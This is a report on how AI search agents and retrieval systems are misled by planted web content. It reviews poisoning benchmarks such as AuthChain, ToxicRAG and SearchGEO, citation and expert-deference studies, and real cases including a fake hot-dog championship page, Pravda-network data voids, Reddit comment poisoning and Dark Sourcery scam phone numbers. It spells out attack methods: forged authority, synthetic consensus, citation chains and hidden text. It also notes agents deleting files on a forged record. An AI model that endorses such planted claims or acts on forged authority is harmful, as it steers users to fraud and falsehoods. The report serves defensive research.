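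Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, measured AuthChain again on four small models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. It succeeded in 80–83% of cases on Natural Questions, 67–70% on HotpotQA and 53–61% on MS-MARCO. Both studies tested Llama 3 8B:

| Dataset | Success rate in *One Shot Dominance* | Success rate in *ToxicRAG* | Genuine passages in the *ToxicRAG* corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 76% | 83% | 115–127 |
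| HotpotQA | 85% | 69% | 200 |
| MS-MARCO | 79% | 53% | 9,139 |

The differences are hard to explain because several things changed at once. Lu and colleagues used another retriever and had a language model judge whether the response adopted the false answer, a stricter rule than looking for that answer anywhere in the text. Their corpora were tiny, and each received 100 planted documents. On Natural Questions, planted documents, including some written for other questions, made up 46% of what the retriever fetched. Each result comes from one run of 100 questions, so chance could shift it by about nine percentage points either way. The new figures show that AuthChain still works on small models but are a poor guide to how often it would work on a full-sized corpus.

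Lu and colleagues' own attack attributes the false answer to a group of institutions and adds a story about why the accepted answer no longer holds. It beat AuthChain by 1 to 11 points. Varying the number of named institutions from 5 to 25 made little difference, so endorsers beyond the first five seem to add little. The experiment didn't test one institution or none, so it can't show how much the first few add.

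### Citations can cause doubt

*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) tests whether models accept a claim more readily when it has a citation, as they should if they simply defer to authority. Its benchmark, AuthorityBench, uses 110,282 claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine, about half of them true. Each claim appears once with a citation to a real publication and once with a fabricated citation, for a total of 220,564 prompts. The citations give an author, a venue and a year. Each claim was also presented without a citation as a baseline.

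Three small models answered the full set, and four others, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered a balanced subset of 15,000 prompts. When a true claim came with a fabricated citation, the rate of what the paper calls hallucination rose in all seven models, by between 3 and 22 percentage points:

| Model | Errors on true claims, no citation | Increase with a fabricated citation, in points |
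|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8% | 22.3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 17.6% | 19.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.1% | 15.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 12.5% | 10.2 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 35.9% | 3.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 20.0% | 3.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.0% | 3.2 |

This is an odd result, since the citation supported the correct claim. It is hard to interpret partly because a response counted as a hallucination if a second language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled it as one. This judge received the claim's true status and the details of the citation, and returned only yes or no. Its labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample of 1,500 responses (a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the label does not distinguish a response that denies the true claim from one that accepts it and adds a false detail, perhaps about the cited work. The paper does not print the judge's instructions, which might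 have shown how it treated such cases.

Some models seem to treat a citation as a reason to reject a claim, whether the claim is true or false. Khurana and colleagues instead interpret the increase in errors on true claims as models denying correct facts under pressure from authority. But in Llama 3.1, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the three models whose errors on true claims rose most, fabricated citations reduced errors on false claims, by up to 13.9 points in Llama. The Gemma models and Phi-4 made more errors on false claims, as expected if they deferred to the citations, but the increase was at most 4.6 points.

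Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, so fabrication was not the only cause. One reason may be that the citation did not fit the claim. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7% with a legal citation and 36% with a citation from another field. Legal claims were the most robust overall, though their low baseline error rates and distinctive citation style may explain much of that. Error rates for true general-knowledge claims with fabricated citations reached 78%.

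The prestige of the venue had a negligible effect. Across four tiers of journals and other outlets, error rates differed by at most 3.7 points in any model and did not rise or fall steadily with rank. Someone who invents a reference would apparently gain little by naming a famous journal. A journal's reputation may still affect models, because a famous name could make a model more likely to accept a claim in some cases and less likely in others, and the two effects could cancel out in the error rate.

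The paper also describes a true claim with a fabricated citation as the worst condition for every model, but its tables contradict this. Gemma 3 4B made errors on 24% of those prompts and on 42% of false claims with no citation. DeepSeek V3.2 also made more errors on the uncited false claims, though the difference was smaller.

AuthChain is comparable to AuthorityBench's tests of false claims with fabricated citations, which found either small harm or a benefit. The two studies probably do not conflict, because AuthorityBench attached a brief reference to a bare claim, whereas AuthChain places its endorsement in a longer argument that a retriever has already selected as relevant to the question. But the comparison casts doubt on whether an impressive reference is enough to deceive a model.

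### Deference rises with the expert's rank

Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, measured deference more directly. They gave 11 models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. They followed each question with one line saying that a particular person thought the answer was, for example, B. In medicine, the person was a first-year student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. The endorsed answer was sometimes wrong. The line never included an argument, so endorsements of the same answer differed only in the person's standing.

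The clearest example is an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. It got 54.3% right without an endorsement. The table shows the change in percentage points:

| Endorser | Endorses the right answer | Endorses a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
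| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When the physician endorsed a wrong answer, accuracy fell to about 19%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The paper's text describes the first-year student's effect as near zero, but its table lists the 12.7-point drop shown here, and two Gemma models had similar drops. Endorsement by a low-ranking person may make a model less likely to choose an answer, even a correct one.

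The physician's endorsement also made the model more certain of its mistakes. Mammen and colleagues measured certainty by entropy, which is zero when a model puts all its probability on one answer and grows as the probability spreads out. A wrong endorsement from the physician lowered entropy by 0.261, while wrong endorsements from the three junior people raised it. An operator who treats low confidence as a warning sign would therefore get less warning where false authority was most effective.

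The pattern has exceptions. Qwen-2.5-14B got more algebra questions right when a professor endorsed a wrong answer than with no endorsement. The gain was smaller with a professor than with a high-school student, though, so rank still had an effect. The odd result may come from the scoring method, because the researchers took the probabilities of the answer letters directly, without having the models write anything first. This may have made the baselines unreliable. Phi-4 scored only 18% on the algebra questions with no endorsement. The method also weakens the paper's claim that reasoning models are no safer, since it gave them no chance to reason.

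Mammen and colleagues then tried to remove the bias from inside the model. For about 30 questions in each field, they wrote correct answers in the style of a leading expert and in the style of a novice, without saying who was speaking. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading, and took the average difference at each layer:

v = mean(expert-style activations) − mean(novice-style activations)

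Subtracting v from the model's activations as it worked on a question, mostly in its middle layers, moved accuracy back towards the baseline when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Adding v made low-ranking endorsers more persuasive. The model therefore seems to represent an expert's style and an expert's title in related ways. This suggests that a document written in a professional tone could gain some authority without naming anyone, though the experiment did not test that. Most customers of a commercial model cannot use this method because they cannot alter the model's activations. Subtracting v may also make the model ignore physicians who are right, since the paper reports its effect only for wrong endorsements.

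### When deference is reasonable

That last problem points to an objection to calling any of this a bias. Experts are usually right, and a model that knows less than a physician should follow the physician. The MedQA figures support the objection. If G is the gain in accuracy from a correct endorsement and L is the loss from a wrong one, following the endorser pays off on average when the share of correct endorsements is greater than

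L / (G + L)

For DeepSeek-R1, this threshold is 35.6 / (38.1 + 35.6), or 48%. If a physician were right 90% of the time, the endorsements would raise the model's accuracy by about 31 points. Phi-4-Reasoning, which scores 69.5% unaided, gains 28.6 points when the endorsements are correct and loses 37.9 when they are wrong, so its threshold is 57%. The calculation assumes that physicians are as accurate on the questions the model finds hard as on the others. Still, training these models to disregard experts would make them worse at medical questions whenever the endorsements were genuine.

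The calculation fails when an attacker writes the endorsement. The physician's 90% record describes statements that physicians really made. An attacker attaches the title only to false answers, so none of the endorsements are correct and the model incurs the full loss every time. The mistake is therefore to defer to an expert without evidence that the expert made the statement. The model in this experiment never had such evidence, because true and false endorsements differed only in the answer letter.

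Models also differ widely in how readily they act on false authority. In *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, Leong (2026) tested 46 model endpoints with the same falsely authoritative record. The share of trials in which an agent deleted files because of that record ranged from 0% to 100% across endpoints.

Chang and colleagues recommend that systems assess the credibility and provenance of the evidence in a document instead of relying on the authority of its statements. For the shopping blog's post, the software could look for the ruling in the consumer agency's own publications. If the ruling is there, the chatbot can cite the agency instead of the blog. If it is not, the software should not treat the post as more credible because it names the agency.

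## Invented and impersonating web pages in public chatbots

In the tests of AuthChain and similar attacks, researchers put the false documents into the corpus themselves. Misleading a public chatbot that searches the web doesn't require this access, because anyone can publish a page and wait for a search engine to index it. In February 2026, Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, tried this with a page about eating hot dogs.

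### The invented hot-dog championship

Germain had received a tip that AI tools were easy to manipulate, he said in a Scientific American interview, *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. He put a page called "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs" on his personal website. According to his article *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), he wrote on the page that competitive hot-dog eating was a popular hobby among technology reporters, and he based his ranking on the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship, which does not exist. He ranked himself first, above some invented reporters and a few real ones who had agreed to appear, including Drew Harwell of the Washington Post.

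Less than 24 hours later, Germain asked chatbots about the best hot-dog-eating tech journalists. Google's Gemini app and AI Overviews repeated his claims, as did ChatGPT, but Anthropic's Claude did not. The chatbots' answers sometimes included a remark that the page might be a joke, so Germain added a statement that it was not satire. For a while, the chatbots seemed to give the page more weight, although the statement was not evidence because Germain had written it along with the rest of the page.

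The page was less than a day old when the chatbots repeated its claims, and developers collect training data months before they release a model, so the chatbots can only have found the page through search. This makes the damage easier to repair, since a false page loses its influence once the search engine drops it. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) discusses the case, but its title suggests that the models learned the story in training.

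Germain published the page on his own site under his own name and impersonated nobody, so a check of who issued it would have found nothing wrong. Any authority the page had came from the championship's official-sounding name and the real journalists on the list, much as AuthChain's documents gain authority from invented endorsements.

The test shows that one person can do this in an afternoon, but it involved only one page on one frivolous topic, so it can't establish how often such attempts work. Claude's better result is also hard to interpret, because the model may have recognized the joke or its search may have returned different pages.

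### Data voids

Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* points out that Google's search trend for hot-dog-eating journalists is a flat line. Almost nobody had searched for the topic, which made it easy to dominate. Researchers call this kind of gap a data void, meaning a query with few or no relevant web pages. Michael Golebiewski of Microsoft introduced the term in 2018, and he and the researcher danah boyd developed it in a study of how propagandists exploit search engines.

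A search engine ranks the available pages against each other, so if only one page addresses a question, it will probably come first even when its author has no reputation. In a data void, where few pages address a question, a chatbot easily retrieves a false page because hardly any others compete for space in the prompt. The model also easily accepts the page's claims, because neither the other pages nor its training contradicts them.

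The shop has published a refund policy, so its refund period is not a data void. But if a customer asks whether she can return her purchase at a locker in the railway station, and the shop has never written about lockers, a forger who publishes a page on "station returns" has the only document that answers her question. Google has long said that about 15% of each day's searches are ones it has never seen before, so unusual questions are common as a group. Most of the resulting voids do no harm, because nobody has a reason to fill them.

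When a company's official site disappears, it can also leave a void for impostors to fill. TechSpot reports that after the site of the British shoe and bag retailer Russell & Bromley had gone, the scam-checking service Ask Silver found links to clones of the shop in ChatGPT's shopping results. These clones accept orders, deliver nothing and steal the buyer's payment details. ChatGPT also linked to clones of the furnishings retailer Dunelm, which is still trading, so a missing official site helps an impostor but is not essential.

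Data voids close when other people write about the subject. A week after the BBC published Germain's article, an anonymous commenter on Schneier's blog posted an answer from Grok, xAI's chatbot, that described the hot-dog page as deliberately fake and explained the experiment. Nobody has verified the comment. If it is accurate, Grok had probably found the news coverage, which did not exist when Germain ran his test.

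Marketers can profit from these weaknesses. ConsumerAffairs reports a September 2026 test by Fractl, a digital marketing agency, in which six of nine models recommended a fictional company in 94–100% of runs. The result makes it less likely that Germain was just lucky. But Fractl has a commercial interest in the finding, since its clients pay to be noticed, and a test with an invented company is weak evidence of how a newcomer would do against established competitors.

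### The dispute over the Pravda network

Data voids are also central to a disagreement about Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. Ynetnews' *From Russia to Iran* credits NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, with exposing the network. In an audit published in March 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims the network spread, and they repeated the claims in about a third of 450 answers. NewsGuard concluded that the network was "grooming" language models, which means publishing in bulk so that chatbots absorb its version of events. NewsGuard sells its ratings and records of false claims to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in the problem.

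In *LLMs Grooming or Data Voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found that four chatbots repeated disinformation in only 5% of their answers and referred to Kremlin-linked sites in only 8%, usually with a note that the source was unreliable or the claim disputed. The references mostly appeared when reputable outlets had written little about the subject, so the researchers attributed them to data voids rather than to successful grooming.

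The two rates measure different things. NewsGuard's test should produce more failures than ordinary questions would, because NewsGuard chose claims that it knew the network had promoted, and some of its prompts imitated a user who already believed the claim or wanted help spreading it. The subjects on which the models failed are better evidence for the data-void explanation, since a network that had changed how the models represent events in general should also affect answers on well-covered subjects.

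The network can still do harm under that explanation, because a publisher that produces millions of articles will fill many voids, whether or not it plans to. But the explanation affects which remedies would work. Removing the network's articles from training data would do little to stop a chatbot from finding them by searching. Reliable coverage of the neglected subjects would help, as would chatbots that declined to answer when their only sources were obscure. Developers have since replaced the chatbots tested in both studies, so neither rate describes current ones.

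### Adding a comment to a popular page

*Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) showed that popular questions are also vulnerable, even though many pages compete to answer them. The Cornell Tech study examined deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. For common topics such as investments, antivirus software and restaurants, the agents kept returning to the same pages on sites where users write the content, including Reddit and Wikipedia.

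An attacker can exploit that overlap by adding a short text to one page that the agents already fetch often, without having to build a site or get it ranked highly in search results. The text then reaches the agents whenever a user's question leads to that page. With as few as 13 words planted on a single page, the agents retrieved the text in 57–76% of runs on a topic and cited it in 38–51% of their reports.

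Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026) describes the second range as the share of sessions in which the text inserted a recommendation. But the researchers counted citations, and a report can cite a comment without recommending what it advertises. The figures also apply to pages chosen because agents fetch them often, and a comment on a random Reddit page would have far less effect.

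The method defeats reputation scores based on a site's address. Under the domain weights in *MIRAGE*, the same 13 words would count for more than four times as much on Wikipedia as on a forum, regardless of who wrote them.

According to Tom's Guide's *A 13-word Reddit comment can trick AI search into recommending scams*, the researchers tried blocking user-generated sites, screening sources before the agent used them and scanning the finished answer. None of these worked well without making the answers worse. Blocking user-generated sites, for example, would remove comments from diners, which people usually want when they ask for a good restaurant. A filter for unnatural text backfired because the planted comments read more fluently than real users' comments.

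Some companies already seem to be using this technique. 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* reports that, according to moderators of Reddit's biohacking forum, sellers of peptides and hormone therapy had been secretly posting there so that chatbots would pick up their messages. The motive is the moderators' own assessment. Their account shows that people are attempting the technique, but not that it changed the chatbots' answers.

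### Dark Sourcery and false support numbers

Fraudsters have a stronger motive than advertisers. A traveller who asks a chatbot for an airline's telephone number may get a single number that connects to a criminal. *Google AI Overviews Directs Users to Scam Phone Numbers* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident database, records that Google's AI Overviews repeatedly displayed scam numbers and that victims reported financial losses and unauthorized charges. An AI model wrote the entry's summary, so it is weak evidence for the details. In December 2025 the security company Aurascape reported false support numbers in answers from Perplexity and Google, according to Gizmodo.

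In September 2026 another security company, Vigilance Security, published research on a campaign it calls Dark Sourcery. Its researchers found false telephone numbers, email addresses and login pages that used the names of 374 well-known brands. Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* lists Delta, Lufthansa, Airbnb, Chase and Wells Fargo among the brands. The attackers post the false contact details in fake help pages, PDF files, reviews and forum threads, and try to get search engines to rank that material highly. They do not break into the companies' systems.

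All these brands have official websites, so the attackers' pages have to compete with real information. The attackers publish the same number on many sites of different kinds. Some are university and government websites, which search engines and users tend to trust, and others are social media sites, where the number looks like advice from other customers. This is called synthetic consensus, in which several documents by one author are made to look like independent agreement. In the Heidelberg experiment, repetition outweighed a government source, which suggests that a chatbot could give the false number even when its search also finds the real one. The official site may also not answer the user's exact question. Globes mentions searches about cancelling a flight or a branch's opening hours, and a page written for one of those could match the question better than an airline's general contact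 page.

Taking the posts down does not solve the problem quickly. Thousands of new ones appear each day, according to Globes, and archived copies still supply the false contacts after a site deletes the original.

The researchers called some of the numbers. Kurir's *Pitate ChatGPT za pomoć, a on vas može poslati prevarantima* reports that the people who answered offered help with a flight booking or a bank account, and that the conversation could then turn to the caller's card details. Globes instead describes a professional-sounding call centre that does offer the service but charges far more than the official price. The two accounts may describe different numbers.

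The figure of 374 counts brands whose names the attackers used, not brands for which a chatbot gave out a false number or people who lost money. ilsoftware.it's *Dark Sourcery colpisce 374 aziende manipolando le risposte dei chatbot* notes that the figure is Vigilance Security's own and that nobody has established the campaign's full extent. Vigilance Security sells protection against such threats. The calls are good evidence that the fraud is real, but there is no comparable evidence of how common it is.

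### Fake and abandoned shops in shopping answers

Podqi's study of shopping questions does give a rate. Podqi sells brand protection, which includes finding counterfeit shops, and ran the study with Gauge, a company that analyses AI search. Both benefit when brands worry about what chatbots recommend. In September 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five questions about each of 151 brands, such as where to buy the brand and whether it had regional websites. unwire.hk's *AI 購物搜尋推薦假網店 研究發現有問題網站比例近一成* (2026) reports 6,795 answers, which works out at three per chatbot for each question about each brand.

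The researchers then checked the domain records, redirects and security certificates of all 4,437 websites that the chatbots had mentioned, and whether the prices made sense. They classed 718 sites as risky. A risky site appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, or 9% overall. In 57% of these cases the chatbot presented the site as a place to shop, in 34% it listed the site without comment, and in 9% it gave a warning. About 5% of all the answers therefore recommended a risky site.

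Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports that Podqi's analysts could not explain the gap between the chatbots. The gap is wider when warnings are counted, because ChatGPT gave one in 24% of the answers where it showed a risky site, compared with 2% for Perplexity. Users therefore saw a risky site without a warning in roughly 6% of ChatGPT's answers and 15% of Perplexity's. Warnings did not always help. For example, ChatGPT told users that copies of Birkenstock shoes were common on cut-price marketplaces, then cited birkenstockonsales.com, a dead domain, as a source.

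Of the 718 "risky" sites, 351 were suspected fakes and 367 were dead, meaning that they led nowhere or showed an empty page. Podqi included the dead sites because anyone can buy an abandoned domain and open a counterfeit shop there. This danger is real, but a user who clicks a dead link today loses only a little time. The published figures do not separate the 9% of answers into those that contained a suspected fake and those that contained only a dead link.

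Questions about regional websites and international delivery produced a risky site in 16% of answers, compared with 6% for questions that simply asked where to buy the brand. Around 40 of the brands affected by the regional question had no local shop. If a brand has no French site, a user who asks for one encounters a data void, which someone can exploit by owning a domain that combines the brand's name with "france". Of the risky sites in these answers, 36% had a country ending or the name of a region in their address. When the simple question about where to buy the brand produced a risky site, the chatbots warned the user in only one of the 82 answers.

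Large brands had about half as many problems as small ones, probably because there are more genuine pages about them for a chatbot to use instead of fake ones. But their customers got little protection when something went wrong, as only 4 of 125 risky answers included a warning.

These percentages describe Podqi's questions, not everyday shopping. The sample included streetwear labels that counterfeiters often copy, and Podqi wrote the questions in advance. It also used AI models to classify the websites, with a different model in each of the two rounds of testing, so some classifications may be wrong or inconsistent.

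Two other counts are easy to mistake for measurements of fraud. In 2025, the security company Netcraft asked for the login pages of 50 brands, according to Techlicious. The marketing agency Seer Interactive checked support numbers in *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*.

| Test | What counted as a failure | Result | Evidence of fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netcraft | Login domain did not belong to the brand | 33 of 97 domains | No active phishing sites identified |
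| Seer Interactive | Incorrect telephone number | 36% | Not measured; a wrong number may be a plain error |
| Podqi | Answer showed a fake, counterfeit or dead site | 9% of answers | 351 of 718 risky sites were suspected fakes |

In Netcraft's test, 5 of the 33 wrong domains belonged to unrelated companies and the other 28 were unregistered or inactive. Apparently nobody had caused these errors deliberately, although a criminal who registered one of those 28 addresses could profit from later errors. None of the three tests can separate a chatbot's own errors from the effect of planted pages. That requires a controlled test of search agents, such as SearchGEO, in which researchers know which pages are false.

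### The companies' responses

Google's spam update of 24 June 2026 added attempts to manipulate AI-generated answers in Search to its documented violations, according to Truelogic, which cites Search Engine Journal. Demoting a page in Google's ordinary rankings should also make it less likely to shape an AI Overview. The rule gives Google no control over what ChatGPT or Perplexity retrieves. Dark Sourcery was still active three months after the update, and Gemini still showed risky shops in 4% of Podqi's tests. Neither piece of research has an earlier figure for comparison, so the update may still have reduced the problem.

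When the Dark Sourcery researchers reported their findings, Google replied that misleading AI-generated information was "out of scope" for its Vulnerability Reward Program, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws. People who find such campaigns therefore get no reward for reporting them to the security team. Google had already made the attackers' conduct a spam violation, so its decision was narrower than a refusal of responsibility, which is how Globes presents it.

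OpenAI closed the researchers' report as "not reproducible", saying that a model's answers vary from one query to the next. Answers do vary, and ConsumerAffairs reports that about half of the recommended brands changed when researchers asked the same question twice. This variation is a good reason to ask each question many times and report a rate, but it doesn't justify disregarding documented scams. A false number that appears in one answer out of twenty will still reach many people if enough of them ask.

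Most of the impersonated companies that the researchers contacted also declined to act, since nobody had breached their systems. But only those companies can publish an authoritative contact page for each question their customers ask, which would leave less room for impostors. According to Tom's Guide, Reddit told 404 Media that it had fought spam and coordinated manipulation for two decades and had recently begun to challenge accounts that looked automated, though a person who types 13 words by hand would probably pass that check.

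In response to Podqi's study, OpenAI said it was still improving its safeguards against deceptive shopping sites, and Perplexity said it had never claimed to be 100% accurate. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT et Gemini peuvent vous diriger vers de faux sites marchands* quotes a Google spokesperson, who pointed to the source links that Gemini displays so that users can check its answers. But if the link leads to a fake shop, a convincing copy will appear to confirm what the chatbot said. Podqi advises shoppers to treat any "official" address from a chatbot as unverified and to look for the local shop through the brand's main website.

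## Forged institutions and false agreement in search results: the SearchGEO test

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents SearchGEO, a controlled test of how often a planted page, once a chatbot has found it, turns into advice to the user. The audits of public chatbots could not establish this. SearchGEO is named after generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of writing web pages so that AI systems will use them in their answers. The researchers replaced a few real search results with pages they had prepared, and compared the agents' answers with and without the replacements.

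The SearchGEO test measured endorsement, where the agent's final answer presents the attacker's claim, product or service as trustworthy. Retrieval alone is not endorsement, because an agent can read a false page and ignore it. Endorsement also differs from obeying a hidden instruction, since an agent can refuse a command planted in a page and still repeat a false statistic from that page. In the refund example, the chatbot endorses the forged notice if it tells the customer she has 90 days, but not if it mentions the notice only to warn her that it may be fake.

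### Real results with a few substitutions

The test has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer technology. One asks about supplements for type 2 diabetes, and others are about retirement investments, tenants' rights or password managers. For each question, the researchers prepared a reference answer, checked it against authoritative sources, and invented a product or service for the attacker to promote.

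The agents searched Google through a program that answered the first search with ten stored Google results, of which the researchers had replaced either one or three with planted pages. Closely related follow-up searches could return the planted pages again, but any other search went to the live web and returned only real pages. An agent could therefore look for evidence beyond the planted pages.

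Each of the 13 models answered every question once with unaltered search results as a baseline and six times with planted pages. That makes 308 cases per model, 264 of them attacks. After the researchers corrected one wrong label, no model had endorsed an attacker's product in any of the 572 baseline cases. If a model endorses the product in an attack case, the planted pages are therefore almost certainly the reason.

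### Five attack modes

Two of the five modes exploit differences between what people and software see. In the hidden-text mode, a page looks harmless in a browser but contains extra text that the agent's software reads. Chen and colleagues tested this mode twice, once with an instruction to the agent and once with a false statement, so the five modes make six attack runs. In the snippet mode, the search result's summary promotes the product, although the page itself never mentions it.

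The other three modes use no instructions to the agent and no hidden content. Forged authority uses one page that appears to come from an expert or institution, with invented credentials. Synthetic consensus uses three pages of different kinds, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, that recommend the same product without mentioning each other. In the authority-plus-citation chain, an apparent institution publishes a finding, a review cites it, and a forum thread cites both.

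For the shop, such a chain might begin with an invented consumer institute ruling that refunds are available for 90 days. A blog reports the ruling, and a forum user links to both the institute and the blog. A careful reader would notice that all three pages depend on the institute and would count them as one piece of evidence.

| Mode | Results replaced | Average ASR, 13 models | ASR, Gemini 3 Flash |
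|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | 1 | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Hidden false statement | 1 | 2.4% | 18.2% |
| Misleading snippet | 1 | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Forged authority | 1 | 14.2% | 27.3% |
| Synthetic consensus | 3 | 24.8% | 72.7% |
| Authority plus citation chain | 3 | 37.2% | 65.9% |

On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden false statements succeeded eight times as often as hidden instructions in the same place. Chen and colleagues argue that safety training mostly teaches models to recognize and refuse instructions, which a false statement doesn't contain.

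The gap between forged authority and synthetic consensus does not measure the effect of agreement alone, because forged authority plants one page and synthetic consensus plants three. Synthetic consensus and the citation chain are easier to compare. The chain did at least as well as synthetic consensus on 11 of the 13 models, all except Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. Chen and colleagues suggest that a conspicuous authority can prompt a model to check, while plain agreement gives it nothing to check. But the differences on those two models were only one and three questions out of 44, so they may be chance.

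### Differences between models and subjects

The overall attack success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5.4-mini was also low at 0.8%, and all three Gemini models were above 20%. These figures include the three kinds of attack that almost never worked, which a real attacker would avoid. The citation chain, for example, succeeded in 75% of cases against Gemini 3.5 Flash, whose overall rate was 25.8%.

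Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model than Sonnet, had an attack success rate (ASR) of 12.5%. Chen and colleagues warn that users who pay less may get a less safe model without being told, because cheaper models can be easier to mislead.

The most resistant models resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet flagged planted pages as possibly coordinated and answered from the remaining results. GPT-5.4-mini searched only 1.4 times per question on average, and the researchers think it relied mainly on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches and had an attack success rate of 9.1%. Searching more is not enough by itself, since Gemini 3 Flash searched about twice as often as GPT-5.4-mini but was less resistant.

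The citation chain's success rate also varied with the subject of the question. Averaged over all models, it was 18% for finance, 23% for health, 42% for law and 66% for consumer technology. One likely reason is that the models' training data covers the standard advice on diabetes or retirement saving, whereas a VPN service missing from that data could easily exist.

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) supports this explanation with a similar test. Luo and Chen took genuine search results for 225 products and replaced the main brand name in the top three pages with an invented one. Averaged over 12 models, the invented brand appeared in 82% of answers about restaurants but only 23% of answers about phones and computers. Luo and Chen also asked six of the models for recommendations without search results. The more the models agreed on real brands in a product category, the less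 often the attack tended to succeed there (a correlation of −0.65). Prior knowledge therefore seems to protect a model, much as plentiful genuine pages protect a search engine from a data void.

### One, two or three sources

Chen and colleagues then tested Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model, with different numbers of planted pages. In the synthetic consensus mode, one page produced an endorsement in 39% of cases, two pages in 55% and three in 77%. The rate also rose with more pages in the citation chain mode. When the researchers instead added copies of one forged-authority page, the rate stayed roughly flat. The three-page consensus attack had succeeded in 73% of cases in the main test, so differences of a few points between runs mean little.

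Giving weight to separate sources is reasonable. Suppose a good product is three times as likely as a bad one to get a favourable review. Three independent favourable reviews then multiply the odds that the product is good by 3 × 3 × 3, or 27, but three copies of one review multiply them only by 3. Gemini's answers roughly fit this reasoning, but one author produced all three pages. The pages apparently contained some signs of this, because Claude Sonnet noticed them.

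Copies made little difference in SearchGEO, whereas in the Heidelberg experiment repeating a social media user's table outweighed a government source. Differences between the tests may explain this. The Heidelberg models had to choose one of two values, and an extra copy meant that two of the three tables in the prompt supported the same value. In SearchGEO, three copies fill three of ten places, the other results discuss real products, and the model can leave out the unfamiliar one. Schuster and colleagues also measured changes in probability, while SearchGEO records only whether the answer endorses the product, so copies could make an endorsement somewhat more likely without producing many more of them. The Heidelberg models were also smaller and answered without reasoning first.

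Neither experiment shows why additional sources are persuasive. Chen and colleagues copied only the forged-authority page, not a page from the consensus set, so they changed the kind of page along with the repetition. Each distinct source also added new wording and details, and the Heidelberg results suggest that extra text may matter more than an extra name. Showing agents one text under three site names, and then three texts under one name, would help separate the effect of more text from the effect of more names.

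The position of the three pages made no significant difference. Synthetic consensus succeeded in 77% of cases when the pages were at the top of the results, 64% when they were in the middle and 77% when they were at the bottom. Luo and Chen found a strong position effect when they planted a single page. It fooled the two most vulnerable models 27% of the time in first place, but the rate across six models was only 1–4% in any lower place. A single page may need the top position to be noticed, and agreement among three pages may remove that need, but the two tests also used different models.

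### Influence without endorsement

An attack that fails to produce an endorsement can still affect the answer. Chen and colleagues scored each answer from 0, when it matched the reference answer, to 1, when the attacker's product had replaced it. They then subtracted the score that the same model got on the same question in the clean baseline:

shift = score with planted pages − score without them

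The researchers call it a silent shift when an attack moves an answer's score by at least 0.3 from the baseline, for example from 0.10 to 0.45, without producing an endorsement. Silent shifts occurred in 15.0% of failed citation-chain attacks, 9.6% of failed forged-authority attacks, 8.8% of failed consensus attacks, and 2.5–2.7% of failed attacks using hidden text or misleading snippets. Hidden text and misleading snippets almost never worked, so their rate may be roughly what random differences between two runs produce. If so, Claude Sonnet's rate of 3.0% is weak evidence of any influence, but the 15.0% for citation chains is well above that level.

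Some silent shifts may be endorsements that the scoring missed. In every mode, the largest shift was at least 0.88, and a score near 1 is supposed to mean the answer recommends the attacker's product. Such an answer should have counted as an endorsement, so one of the two scores was probably wrong.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether models would recognize a misled model's answer as bad. For the consumer technology questions, GPT-5.4-mini rated how credible each answer looked, from 0 to 1, without knowing whether there had been an attack. The model that gave the answer also rated it by the same criteria.

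| Outcome of the attack | Rating by GPT-5.4-mini | Rating by the answering model |
|---|---|---|
| Failed (669 answers) | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Succeeded (189 answers) | 0.30 | 0.61 |

A model that accepted the planted pages will probably also accept an answer based on them, so asking it to check its own work is a weak safeguard. GPT-5.4-mini's low ratings are more encouraging, because they suggest a second model could catch many misled answers. The comparison does not prove that models favour their own answers. Most of the successful attacks were on easily misled models, which might rate any answer generously, and the researchers did not have them rate other models' answers.

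### A warning prompt and an agent framework

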